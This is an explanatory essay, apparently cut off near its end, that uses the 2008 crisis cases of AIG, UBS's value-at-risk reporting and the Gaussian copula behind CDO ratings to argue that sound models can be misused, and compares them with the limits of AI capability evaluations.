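# How institutions turn sound models into disasters: the 2008 crisis and the evaluation of AI

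## How a sound model can still cause harm

Most banks, insurers and AI companies test a model before they rely on it. A model can pass its tests and still contribute to a disaster because of what the institution does with the results. The best-documented cases come from the 2008 financial crisis, because the rescues and official inquiries that followed made many internal records public. A similar problem now arises when AI companies test language models for dangerous abilities.

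American International Group (AIG) was the largest insurer in the world before the crisis. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, contracts under which AIG collected a regular fee and promised to cover the loss if a bond defaulted. By the end of 2007, it had sold $78 billion of this protection on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), according to *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2014). A CDO is a security that pools debts, in this case largely mortgage debts, and divides the payments into layers. AIG mostly covered the "super-senior" layer, which takes losses last.

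The subsidiary used an in-house model to decide which deals were safe enough. Gary Gorton, a former Wharton finance professor, had created it, and Forster (2010), an executive at the subsidiary, described how it worked in *Testimony of Andrew Forster Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*. The model took the credit ratings of the bonds in each pool, marked some of them down, assumed that investors would recover unusually little after a default, and applied default rates from a recession worse than any since the Second World War. AIG used the result to work out how much loss the lower layers of the CDO had to absorb before the super-senior layer was safe. It then added a cushion and sold protection only above that point. The modeled chance of no loss was 99.85%.

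Forster said explicitly that the model measured the likelihood of default, not the market value of the securities. But many of AIG's contracts required it to pay after a default and also to post collateral when the market value of an insured CDO fell far enough, and a downgrade of AIG's own credit rating could increase the amount. The banks on the other side of the contracts began asking for collateral around July 2007. By September 16, 2008, the day of the government rescue, the portfolio had lost more than $33.9 billion and AIG had posted $22.4 billion in collateral. The demands had grown by $8.6 billion between September 12 and September 15, the day all three big rating agencies downgraded the company.

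Specialist bond insurers such as MBIA and Ambac sold similar protection on different terms. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the official US report on the crisis, notes that insurance rules forbade these firms to pay out until actual losses occurred. A good default model would have covered most of what could drain cash from a firm like that. The same model at AIG left out the thing that drained the cash first. (MBIA and Ambac lost heavily anyway, once the defaults came.)

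AIG used a default model to run a business that could fail without defaults, and the model's default estimates were probably too optimistic as well. Joseph Cassano, the head of the AIG unit, often called the insured CDOs "money good", meaning that they would pay in full whatever happened to their price. McDonald and Paulson followed the securities up to 2014 and found that some had suffered permanent write-downs. Their figures for the CDOs that AIG had insured are low and probably incomplete, but they also cite *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012), which found average write-downs of 26% on super-senior layers from 2004 and 44% on those from 2005. One crisis cannot refute a probability of 99.85%, but losses on that scale make it hard to believe.

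### Soundness, risk and misuse

US bank regulators call this kind of danger model risk, which they define as the potential for harm from decisions based on a model's output. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other agencies in April 2026, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. According to the guidance, even a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk "if it is misapplied or misused".

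A model's purpose is the job its developers built it for, and its use is the decision someone makes with it. A model is sound if it performs as designed for its purpose, so we can judge whether it is sound only if we know that purpose. A model that correctly ranks mortgages from safest to riskiest may be sound for setting interest rates but useless for predicting how many borrowers will default in a slump.

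Institutions misuse sound models in three main ways, all of which also occur in everyday life. A cook who checks a roast with a fever thermometer has misapplied it, because it is accurate only within the range of human body temperatures. A couple who hear that the chance of rain is 10%, and hire no tent for their wedding because the forecast was "dry", have over-trusted a good forecast. A boxer who sweats off four kilos before the weigh-in, then drinks them back before the fight, has gamed the scale. The scale was accurate, but it told the officials very little about how much he would weigh in the ring.

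The categories overlap in practice. AIG misapplied its default model to contracts with collateral terms, and its managers also trusted the model too much. Forster told the inquiry that, with hindsight, hedging the portfolio in early 2006 would have been prudent. At the time, the risk looked so remote that hedging would have contradicted the credit analysis on which the whole business was based.

Because a model differs from its use, there are two kinds of test. An evaluation of the model tests what it can do, or tends to do, apart from any particular deployment. One example would be checking AIG's default estimates against past recessions. An evaluation of use tests what happens when particular people or institutions rely on the model for a specific purpose. For AIG, that would have meant reading the contracts alongside the model's output, supposing that the CDOs lost a fifth of their market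 value without any defaults, and asking where the cash would come from.

### From mortgages to CDOs

The 2008 cases all involve securities that few people outside finance had heard of, and the way bankers built them explains much of what went wrong. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) gives one of the clearest accounts, drawing on interviews with 77 people who worked in or around these markets.

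A lender sells a pool of mortgages to a legally separate company that exists only for this purpose. The company raises the money to buy them by selling securities to investors, who receive the homeowners' monthly payments. These securities are called asset-backed securities (ABS) or, when the assets are mortgages, mortgage-backed securities. The lender gets its money back at once and can make more loans.

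In most private deals, bankers divided investors' claims on the payments into layers called tranches and fixed the order in which the tranches took losses. Suppose a pool holds $100 million of mortgages, with the top tranche having a claim on $80 million and several lower tranches sharing the other $20 million. If defaults cost the pool $10 million, the lower tranches absorb the whole loss and the top tranche is paid in full. Because the lower tranches take losses first, their investors demand a higher interest rate than investors in the top tranche.

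Rating agencies, chiefly Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, graded each tranche. The highest grade was AAA, which US government bonds also had at the time. Standard & Poor's gave it to a mortgage tranche only if the tranche could withstand defaults on the scale of the Great Depression. The test was stricter for riskier loans. In MacKenzie's illustration, if the test for a standard pool assumed that 10% of the mortgages would default, the test for a pool of risky subprime loans (loans to people with damaged credit histories) might assume 40%. About four-fifths of a typical subprime security received a AAA rating. The grade was an opinion about default or, at Moody's, about expected loss, and did not cover the price the tranche would fetch if its owner had to sell quickly.

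Much still depended on the ratings. In one survey that MacKenzie cites, 74% of US fund managers had rules against buying anything below a minimum rating. Regulators let banks hold much less capital (their own money, which absorbs losses) against highly rated securities. Many buyers of the top tranches, whom one of MacKenzie's interviewees called people "who don't want to think", did no analysis of their own.

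The lower tranches were harder to sell. They were typically rated around BBB, close to the bottom of investment grade, and their traditional buyers asked for the records of the individual loans, spent up to a week examining them, and sometimes refused to buy until the banker changed the pool. Bankers got around these buyers by creating ABS CDOs. They gathered BBB tranches from many different mortgage securities into a new pool, divided the claims on that pool into tranches again, and had the agencies rate the result. "So we created the investor", a Credit Suisse banker told an industry conference. Most of the new securities were rated AAA, although the pool was made up of BBB tranches. The justification was diversification. The agencies assumed that default correlation, the tendency of borrowers or securities to fail together, was fairly low, so a few bad tranches would not sink the pool.

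The structure was more fragile than a single layer of pooling. In the invented example, a BBB tranche might cover only the losses between $5 million and $8 million on the $100 million pool, so once the pool had lost $5 million, another $3 million in losses would wipe out the tranche's owners. A small rise in mortgage losses can therefore ruin a healthy CDO made of slices that thin, if the rise happens across the country at once. That is roughly what happened. Among subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007, 0.10% of the AAA tranches had defaulted by July 2009, compared with 56% of the BBB tranches, and many of the CDOs built from the BBB tranches failed.

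Hedge funds often bought the riskiest piece of a CDO, and other CDOs bought most of the middle. The super-senior piece, often more than half of the CDO, was hard to sell because it paid only about a quarter of a percentage point above the benchmark interest rate. Banks that ran large CDO operations, such as Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, therefore kept much of it themselves or paid firms like AIG to insure it. CDOs were supposed to spread mortgage risk around the world, but they ended up concentrating it in a few institutions at the center of the financial system.

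MacKenzie measures the damage using estimates the International Monetary Fund (IMF) made in October 2008, which put total losses at $1.4 trillion. CDOs made from asset-backed securities accounted for $290 billion of that, the largest single category, with at least half of it falling on banks and another 20 to 25% on insurers. The IMF's *Estimates of Financial Sector Potential Writedowns (2007–10) by Geographic Origin of Assets* (2009) raised the expected write-downs on US residential mortgage securities from $580 billion to $990 billion within six months. Cordell and colleagues later put the eventual losses on these CDOs alone at $420 billion, about two-thirds of the total issued. MacKenzie notes that the CDOs were far from the only cause of the crisis. House prices fell, unemployment rose, and lenders had been making worse loans for years, partly because the CDOs had displaced the demanding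 buyers who used to stop them.

### How AI companies test for dangerous abilities

In AI, a "model" is a trained system, such as the language model behind a chatbot. The Federal Reserve's guidance excludes generative AI, so its vocabulary applies here only by analogy.

Capability evaluations are the tests most relevant to the comparison. They measure whether a model can perform a task, often a dangerous one such as breaking into a computer system. Evaluators start from a threat that worries them. Because they can seldom stage the real thing, they choose tasks that stand in for it, give the model instructions and tools, and score its attempts. Much of the work is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators may write extra software around the model (known as scaffolding), train it further on the dangerous skill, or use a version without safety training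 so that refusals do not hide an ability.

Major decisions rest on evaluation results, including whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it against theft and misuse. Companies cite the results in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and in policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, say that such arguments often depend on two premises: that a model which does not show an ability in testing probably cannot do harm with it, and that weaker warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does. They think both premises are weak. Success at a task establishes that a model can do at least that much, but a model may fail only because the evaluators prompted it badly.

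Their best example comes from tests of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer systems have long since overtaken. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, the model exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When a separate team, Project Naptime, put different scaffolding around the same model, it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

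That model could go into two products. A shop might use it to answer questions about deliveries in a chat window, with no tools or other access. A security firm might give it scaffolding like Naptime's and let it run code and retry indefinitely. The 5% score is a fair guide to the first product but badly misleading about the second. The 71% score doesn't measure the second product's risk either, because that risk also depends on who can give the system orders, which computers it can reach, and whether anyone is watching. These factors are all part of the deployment context, which is the product, tools, permissions, users, safeguards and institution around a model. The bank regulators likewise say that a similar model at two banks may present different risks.

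The analogy between finance and AI is imperfect in one respect. AIG's model produced the number that people relied on, whereas a capability evaluation produces a number about the AI model. An AI company can therefore misuse the model, the score, or both, and a score is as easy to misapply, over-trust or game as any estimate of default risk. In both fields, the question for each case is when a good result for the model is weak evidence about the risk of using it.

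## UBS and the mortgage securities its risk reports left out

The Swiss bank UBS, like Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, built CDOs and kept much of the super-senior layer. In 2007 and the first half of 2008 it wrote down about $42.8 billion, far more than most of its competitors, mostly on securities tied to US mortgages. Half of the write-downs came from super-senior tranches. UBS had counted these tranches as adding no risk in its main measure of market risk, and its reports to senior managers left them out.

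### What value at risk leaves out

That measure was value at risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, give the formal definition. For a loss L and a confidence level α,

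VaR_α(L) = inf{ ℓ : P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α }

VaR is the smallest amount ℓ such that the loss stays at or below ℓ with a probability of at least α. It does not measure how large losses above ℓ could be, which Emmer and colleagues list among the main criticisms of VaR.

Suppose a bank owns a $100 million security with a 99.5% chance of losing nothing and a 0.5% chance of losing all its value. The chance of losing nothing is above 99%, so the 99% VaR is zero. It would also be zero if the security were worth $100 billion. A bank that limited its traders only by VaR would let them buy as much of the security as they liked.

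Adding up VaR figures can also mislead. If the bank owns three of these securities and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 1.5%, so the 99% VaR of the three together is $100 million. A head office that added the three individual figures would report zero.

Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases (here the worst 1%), deals with part of this problem. The single security loses everything in half of those cases and nothing in the other half, so its expected shortfall is $50 million. Emmer and colleagues note that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, recommended switching from VaR to expected shortfall. But expected shortfall still depends on the probabilities the bank puts in. If the bank wrongly believed the chance of failure was 0.001%, the same calculation would give $100,000. Armstrong and Brigo (2019) are more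 pessimistic. In *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, they argue that the whole mathematical family that includes expected shortfall can be ineffective in curbing behavior.

Banks usually estimate VaR from past price movements. For currencies or large company shares, which trade constantly and have long price records, it gives a reasonable idea of the losses on an ordinary bad day. Super-senior CDO tranches, however, were new and rarely traded. Like the invented security, they would almost always lose nothing but occasionally lose a great deal.

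### How $50 billion dropped out of the reports

The fullest official account of the case is *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's public summary of its confidential investigation. The commission, UBS's main regulator, first made the bank investigate itself, then ran its own inquiries and interviewed the people responsible. It confirmed the bank's account in all relevant respects.

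The desk that built CDOs at UBS's investment bank kept the hard-to-sell super-senior tranches as a long-term investment. By the start of the crisis, UBS held about $50 billion of super-senior tranches. *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, by the financial blogger Felix Salmon, quotes a passage from the bank's report to shareholders showing that UBS had bought $20.8 billion of that total from other firms.

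Cheap money made the trade attractive. UBS was rated AA+ and could borrow on good terms, and until the summer of 2007 it passed those terms on to all its businesses, however risky or hard to sell their assets were. The CDO desk could fund a super-senior tranche at this low rate, pay for a hedge, and earn the small difference, but it needed a very large position to make much profit. Such tranches usually yielded a quarter of a percentage point above the benchmark rate, so $50 billion of them would earn $125 million a year over that rate, before the cost of hedging.

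The desk hedged some tranches by buying insurance on the individual security, often from specialist bond insurers. For the largest group, it bought protection against only the first losses, typically 2 to 4% of face value. UBS had chosen that level from a statistical analysis of past price movements, which suggested that the protection would absorb any loss the position could suffer. The desk therefore regarded these tranches as fully hedged.

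UBS counted tranches with a AAA rating and a hedge as "VaR neutral", meaning that they added nothing to the bank's value at risk, so they did not appear in key internal risk reports. The reports to senior managers also showed mortgage positions only after subtracting hedges, and a position with 3% protection disappeared just as one with full insurance did. A limit on the face value of the holdings would have caught this, but most business lines had none. Regulators' capital rules did little to restrain the bank, because its VaR model and the high ratings kept the required capital small.

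Suppose all $50 billion had carried 3% protection and its market value then fell by 20%. The hedge would pay $1.5 billion of the $10 billion loss, leaving $8.5 billion uncovered, or 68 years of income at $125 million a year. The hedge would have fully covered a fall of 3% or less, so "fully hedged" was a fair description as long as prices moved no more than they had in the past.

In reality, some tranches had fuller insurance, and others had no direct hedge yet. According to the passage Salmon quotes, the thinly hedged trades had produced about 63% of the super-senior losses by the end of 2007. The actual fall was also worse than 20%, with write-downs on super-senior holdings reaching about $21.7 billion, or 43% of the $50 billion.

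The firms that sold UBS the fuller insurance had insured many other CDOs too, so they were least able to pay when UBS most needed them to. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that UBS had relied mainly on its internal ratings of these insurers and had not allowed for this connection. The CDO desk also believed that, if it had to, it could sell the entire $50 billion at short notice or buy more hedges. That is a very poor assumption when many banks own the same securities and all become worried in the same month.

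UBS reviewed the thin hedges one transaction at a time, and started each review only after it owned the tranche, which was too late to help. Under its procedure for new lines of business, the bank would have reviewed the trades as a whole and might have capped their total size. It was preparing such a review when the market broke down in mid-2007.

### Greed, faith and missed signals

The regulator looked for evidence that managers had deliberately damaged the bank, or had knowingly taken incalculable risks solely to earn a higher bonus, and found none. It also found no evidence that the risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it.

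The behavior of the business supports this. It kept adding super-senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, months after some competitors had started cutting back, and its managers considered asking for higher limits. An internal paper from the end of May predicted considerable growth in securitization. Some managers thought that completing a CDO and keeping its top layer made the bank safer, because UBS hedged the finished super-senior tranche but not the mortgage securities waiting in its "warehouse" to be packaged.

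People at UBS could sincerely believe the trade was safe and still have bad incentives. The board had set the investment bank ambitious targets for profit and for its position against direct competitors, while keeping what the regulator called a conservative appetite for risk. A trade with steady income and no measured risk seemed to satisfy both demands. Bonuses also encouraged such trades. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, says the bank acknowledged in its report to shareholders that pay had rewarded short-term profits. People who are paid for a trade and believe it is safe have little reason to look for flaws in it. The regulator was not a fully detached judge of the bank, since it acknowledged that supervisors had also failed to recognize the risks in time.

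Several people inside UBS raised relevant points. After losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, a fund business that UBS had set up and then closed in May 2007, the internal auditors analyzed what had gone wrong and told a risk committee that a AAA rating on a super-senior CDO did not mean the same as one on an ordinary bond, because losses could suddenly wipe out the layers below it. The regulator found no sign that anyone followed up this point. The committee did ask for a closer look at whether the investment bank had similar exposures, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

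UBS's own research analysts were also publishing concerns about subprime securities. One presentation to investors was titled "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", and from early 2007 the analysts questioned whether models could value these securities properly at all. The CDO and mortgage desks were seeking higher risk limits that same year.

These signals are easy to overstate in hindsight. Before the crisis, the auditors reviewed the investment bank many times and complained repeatedly about weak systems and approval procedures, but they never warned about subprime securities. The analysts did not expect AAA-rated securities to suffer losses, so they gave no warning about the tranches that caused most of the damage. A manager who had read everything they wrote could still have concluded that the super-senior holdings were safe.

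The journalist Lukas Haessig gives a harsher account of an earlier stress test (an estimate of losses under a chosen bad scenario). UBS risk analysts estimated that if US property prices fell by 20 to 30%, the bank would lose only $500 million on $25 billion of mortgage investments. The result puzzled them, and they advised the bank to stop the business from growing. Haessig says they were told to look for work elsewhere. This is one journalist's account, and it fits poorly with the regulator's picture of honest overconfidence. If it is accurate, the analysts were right to question an implausibly low estimate but had no power to make the bank act on their concerns.

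UBS also turned down a simpler safeguard. Senior managers had noticed the balance sheet's rapid growth by 2005 and discussed capping it. In March 2007 a risk committee rejected hard limits for the time being, and the bank introduced them only in the middle of that year. The regulator accepted the earlier refusals as legitimate business judgment. But a cap would have discouraged this trade without anyone having to predict a housing slump. A business with a fixed amount of balance sheet has reason to drop the assets that earn least per dollar, and super-senior tranches earned very little.

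The managers instead trusted the risk controls. They accepted cheap internal funding partly because they thought the controls would catch any business that took on too much risk. But the controls treated the AAA ratings as correct. According to the regulator, each later check repeated the first mistake, so senior managers received several reassuring measures that all had the same source.

In early 2008 UBS took its US mortgage exposures out of the daily VaR calculation. Risk.net's *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* quotes the bank's explanation that VaR was neither "an adequate measure of the risks in such illiquid positions" nor a suitable tool for controlling them. This reasoning was sound, but it had applied equally in 2006. The reported ten-day VaR fell from 665 million to 306 million Swiss francs, although the exclusion did not reduce the bank's actual exposure. Losses exceeded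 VaR on 11 days that quarter, compared with the average of fewer than one expected from an accurate 99% measure.

### Eleven firms compared

Judging whether UBS's habits were unusual requires comparing it with other firms. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) compares eleven large banks and securities firms, which it does not name. The group, made up of seven supervisory agencies from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, chose firms with a range of results and sent them a long questionnaire. It then met senior managers in November 2007, drew on what it already knew from regular supervision, and discussed its conclusions with the industry in February 2008.

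Most of the firms used VaR as a key indicator, and most said that it had worked as expected, even though in the third quarter of 2007 alone, firms reported between two and sixteen cases in which results fell outside what their VaR had predicted. When they recalculated VaR with newer market data, it rose by 30 to 80% at most firms and by 200% or more at the extreme.

The better performers knew these limitations and used VaR alongside measures built on different assumptions. One firm valued a 95% threshold in place of the usual 99%. Losses exceed the lower threshold more often, and each time managers can ask what happened. Several firms valued simple limits on notional amounts, the face value of positions. These limits require no assumptions about correlations or whether there will be buyers, and they show managers how large a problem could become.

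The Senior Supervisors Group also describes how a super-senior tranche could look harmless in a VaR system. The tranches had no long price history, so some firms used the price history of corporate bonds with the same top rating, which had barely moved in price. The two assets behave differently under stress because a highly rated company mostly gets into trouble for reasons of its own, while a CDO depends on thousands of borrowers exposed to the same economy. As losses use up the layers beneath the super-senior tranche, each further default reduces its value more. Several firms also assumed that the prices of a bond and the insurance on it would keep moving together, so they assigned zero net risk to holding both.

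The firms also differed in how they valued securities. Those that struggled kept pricing super-senior tranches at or near face value while the underlying mortgages deteriorated, often relying on the rating agencies. The stronger firms had built their own expertise and doubted the agencies' ratings of complex securities. When markets froze, some of them ordered traders to sell part of a position to find out what it would fetch. They also watched for disputes over collateral, since another firm's lower valuation of a similar security might be correct. Accurate prices also improved their VaR, because a security recorded at a constant price of 100 appears to have no volatility.

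Most firms also ran stress tests, but several of those with losses had calibrated them to the same historical data as their VaR, so the tests added no new information. Risk managers at some firms also struggled to get senior executives to accept and act on severe scenarios, because the executives found larger shocks less plausible.

Some of the more successful firms shared information between their businesses. When they saw defaults rising in their own consumer lending, they cut back on the mortgage securities they were collecting for CDOs. Some had spotted the main risks by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge at tolerable prices. They also charged each business for the demands it might place on the firm's cash, which UBS did not.

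The supervisors cautioned that they had not studied every major firm, that their findings were judgments based mainly on what the firms told them, and that the turmoil was still going on when they finished. Bear Stearns, a large American securities firm, collapsed within two weeks of publication, so "better performance" here means only performance up to the end of 2007.

The report's findings also call for caution because the supervisors knew who had lost money when they judged whose practices were good, and managers at the successful firms had reason to credit their own skill. The supervisors seldom say how many firms are behind a finding, often writing only "some" or "several". A firm that simply disliked the CDO business, or entered it late, would look prudent in this comparison. The supervisors acknowledge that strategy and appetite for risk affected the results.

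### The model or its use?

UBS's VaR formula correctly calculated what it was defined to measure, but the bank fed it poor estimates, so UBS is not a clear example of a sound model used carelessly. The estimates relied on ratings that underestimated how often mortgages would fail together. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the VaR and stress tests drew on five fairly good years. The Swiss regulator found that the bank's stress scenarios had been far too optimistic, and that harsher settings, which might have anticipated the shock, had been rejected as unrealistic. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the models behind CDOs "tragically wrong" and named UBS among the firms that had believed their own models.

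If UBS had estimated realistically how far prices could fall and changed nothing else, it would have seen that 3% protection was inadequate, and the tranches would have returned to the risk reports. But it would have had to correct the hedging assumption itself. Updating the market data, as other banks did, raised a typical VaR by 30 to 80%. UBS counted the hedged tranches as zero risk, so the same percentage increase would have left them at zero.

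Even with the same bad estimates and no better forecast of house prices, UBS could have reported positions before subtracting hedges, capped their face value, and charged the CDO desk a realistic price for funding. If it had, managers would have seen $50 billion of a single kind of security, financed with the bank's own credit, and would probably have asked about it well before August 2007.

Either correction would probably have reduced the losses, and we can't tell from this case which failure mattered more. The two are also hard to separate. Concluding from past prices that a 3% hedge was enough was an error in the model. UBS then misused the model by dropping the position from its reports because of that conclusion, so nobody was watching $50 billion of securities.

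The comparison of eleven firms also does not separate the quality of the models from how firms used them. Many had similar weaknesses in their VaR but fared very differently, which suggests that how they used it mattered. But the firms that fared better also tended to have better price data, more adaptable models and their own ways of valuing complex securities. Managers who questioned results probably also paid for the work that improved those results.

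The gross figures are the strongest evidence about how UBS used its risk figures, because they are so crude. Face value treats $50 billion of US government bonds the same as $50 billion of super-senior CDOs, so no bank could manage its risks with that number alone. UBS could only have used it to decide where to look, and it needed to look early. The Senior Supervisors Group found that by the second quarter of 2007 it was too late to hedge at a reasonable price, and UBS did not grasp the size of its exposure until August.

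## Credit ratings for repackaged mortgages

UBS's risk controls relied on the AAA ratings of its super-senior tranches. A CDO's ratings depended on a model of how often debts default together. The rating agencies took this model from research on corporate loans, where it worked tolerably well, but it worked poorly on mortgage securities. Bankers then designed CDOs to suit the model, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave more AAA ratings than its own version of the model supported.

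### The Gaussian copula

The model is called the Gaussian copula. In its simplest form it gives each borrower, i, a score with two parts, and borrower i defaults if the score is too low:

√ρ·M + √(1−ρ)·Zᵢ < Φ⁻¹(p)

M is the state of the economy, which is the same for all borrowers, and Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck. M and every Zᵢ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On the right-hand side, p is the borrower's chance of default, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a draw from this distribution has probability p of falling below. If p is 5%, that value is about −1.64.

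The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. At 0 each score depends only on luck, and at 1 every borrower has the same score, so they all default together or not at all. The square roots keep the spread of the scores constant, so changing ρ affects only how much the defaults bunch together, not any one borrower's chance of default.

MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, trace the model to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who solved it for a very large pool of equal loans. Once we fix M, the borrowers' luck averages out, and the share of the pool that defaults is

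Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·M) / √(1−ρ) )

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x. Take p = 5% and ρ = 0.3. In an average economy, with M = 0, about 2.5% of the pool defaults. For more than 30% to default, M has to fall below −2.20, which happens about 1.4% of the time. The same calculation for other correlations gives:

| Correlation ρ | Average share defaulting | Share defaulting when M = 0 | Chance that over 30% default | Largest possible AAA tranche |
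|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 4.1% | 0.014% | 76% of the pool |
| 0.3 | 5% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 48% of the pool |
| 0.8 | 5% | 0.01% | 5.7% | under 1% of the pool |

In the AAA column, a tranche earns the grade if its chance of losing anything is at most 0.1%, assuming that a defaulted loan pays back nothing. The average loss is the same in every row, but at a correlation of 0.8 almost none of the pool can be sold as AAA. The pool with the highest correlation also has the fewest defaults in an ordinary year, so it looks safest on a short record from good times.

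Vasicek's work grew out of a plan to let banks swap company loans so that no bank held too many from one region or industry. The banks were not interested, but the mathematics spread. J.P. Morgan released a simulation built on the same principle in 1997, and S&P followed in November 2001 with its CDO Evaluator software. The software drew 100,000 random scenarios, worked out the defaults in each, and estimated how likely losses were to reach a given tranche. This took about two and a half minutes on a personal computer. Fitch and Moody's brought out similar systems in 2003 and 2004.

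### Two teams and a borrowed number

A CDO made from mortgage securities has two layers of pooling, and the agencies rated them separately. One team rated the mortgage securities, using data on the loans and the Depression-style stress test. Another team, which specialized in CDOs, then put those ratings into its own model, treating each security much like a company's bond. MacKenzie found little sign of conflict over this arrangement, which matched how the agencies already handled CDOs of company debt and saved a lot of work.

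The CDO team needed a default probability for each security, an estimate of how much investors would recover after a default, and a correlation between securities. It could get the first two from ratings and the few defaults on record. Correlation was harder to estimate because mortgage securities had no share prices and had hardly ever defaulted, whereas modelers of companies could use share prices or clusters of past bankruptcies. S&P settled on 0.3 for two securities of the same type, such as two backed by subprime loans. It already used 0.3 for two companies in the same industry. According to one of MacKenzie's interviewees, it had chosen that number partly so that its new software would reproduce the ratings it had given under an older rule of thumb.

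Moody's derived a similar value from its own record of upgrades and downgrades, with some additions based on judgment. Fitch seems to have used 0.55 for subprime securities, but its software ran one year at a time, which weakened the effect. By 2006, Fitch was rating only about 15% of CDOs.

The choice did not look reckless in 2001, when subprime securities made up only 30 to 40% of a typical pool of this kind and other types of lending made up the rest. One estimate, from losses on pairs of mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002, put the correlation at just 0.06, so 0.3 could seem cautious. Critics of the correlations in S&P's software objected to the value of zero it used for companies in different industries, not the 0.3. By 2004 subprime securities commonly filled three-quarters of the pool or more, which made 0.3 the correlation that mattered most to the rating.

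The agencies underestimated the risk of repackaged mortgages because the team rating mortgage securities and the team rating the repackaged ones both gave credit for the same diversification. A company can go bankrupt because its product flopped or its finance director stole the money, and pooling a hundred companies' bonds reduces the effect of such accidents. That justifies making a AAA tranche out of BBB company bonds. But a mortgage security is already diversified. It holds thousands of loans from all over the country, since the agencies penalized pools concentrated in one place. Most of the remaining risk is that house prices fall or unemployment rises nationwide, and combining a hundred such securities does very little to reduce that risk.

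Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one of the rating agencies tried the calculation properly, out of curiosity. They applied Vasicek's version of the copula to the mortgages themselves, spread the simulated losses across different securities, and recorded how often the BBB tranches failed together. The correlation between tranches was about 0.8. They never wrote up the result, because mortgage CDOs were not their responsibility and they knew their method was crude.

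Another interviewee told MacKenzie that even a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs built from BBB tranches uneconomic. In an invented example, a $100 million pool pays 2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, or $2 million a year. Investors accept 0.4 points above the benchmark on the AAA tranche and want 4 points on everything below it. If 75% of the pool can be rated AAA, investors receive $1.3 million of the $2 million, leaving $700,000 for the arranger. If a higher correlation reduces the AAA share to 50%, investors require $2.2 million, which is more than the $2 million available, so the arranger has no reason to create the CDO.

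The agencies did better with a closely related product, the "CDO-squared", which is a CDO made from tranches of other CDOs, in this case ones that held company debt. A single team handled both layers, merging the underlying pools and running the model on the companies themselves. As a result, diversification counted only once, the deals were less profitable, and the market stayed small. The agencies earned fees on these deals too, so the comparison suggests that the division of labor itself caused some of the damage. The comparison is imperfect because merging the loan records behind a mortgage CDO would have taken far more computing. MacKenzie's interviewees still seemed to think this wasn't fully practicable when he spoke to them.

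### Ratings as rules

Credit ratings are opinions, but more than 100 US federal laws and 50 regulations incorporated them, and many investment funds set their own minimum grades. A rating could therefore be useful even to a buyer who did not believe it. A rating agency employee told MacKenzie that, before the crisis, he had discussed with investors an unusual type of CDO that a rival agency had rated AAA. He told them he would have rated it BBB. The investors agreed, but they were still glad of the AAA rating because it let them hold less capital.

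Bankers could download the agencies' software and find out in advance how a proposed CDO would score. Two interviewees in *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) said they had also used optimization programs to search for the pool of securities with the highest yield that would still support a large enough AAA tranche. A third interviewee's firm had developed such a program and sold it to investment banks.

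Suppose two securities are both rated BBB, but one pays 1.5 percentage points above the benchmark and the other pays 2. If the software treats them alike, the optimizer will pick the second, which usually pays more because other investors think it is riskier. After a hundred such choices, the pool is full of securities whose ratings were too generous. The software would have been more accurate on a randomly chosen pool.

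Many people in the business had nothing to check the ratings against. In 2009 one of the two researchers asked a senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs which correlation model it had used, and got a blank stare because the firm had never had its own.

The securities that went into CDOs turned out worse than their ratings implied. In *Lemons and CDOs*, Faltin-Traeger and Mayer (2012) matched the contents of 528 CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007 with a database of more than 84,000 asset-backed securities, most of which were not in those CDOs. Among securities with the same initial rating, those in the CDOs were downgraded at least twice as severely as the others. They had also offered higher initial yields, as one would expect if the people choosing securities for the CDOs were seeking high yields.

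Even after Faltin-Traeger and Mayer allowed for yield and other visible features, the downgrades were 50 to 90% more severe. The sellers may have known things about these securities that outsiders could not have found in the data. The sample contains only CDOs that Ambac or MBIA had insured, so the gap may have been different for other CDOs.

### How using the model changed the mortgages

Optimizers picked out the riskiest existing securities. The success of CDOs probably also made new mortgages riskier, and so made the model less accurate than when the agencies adopted it.

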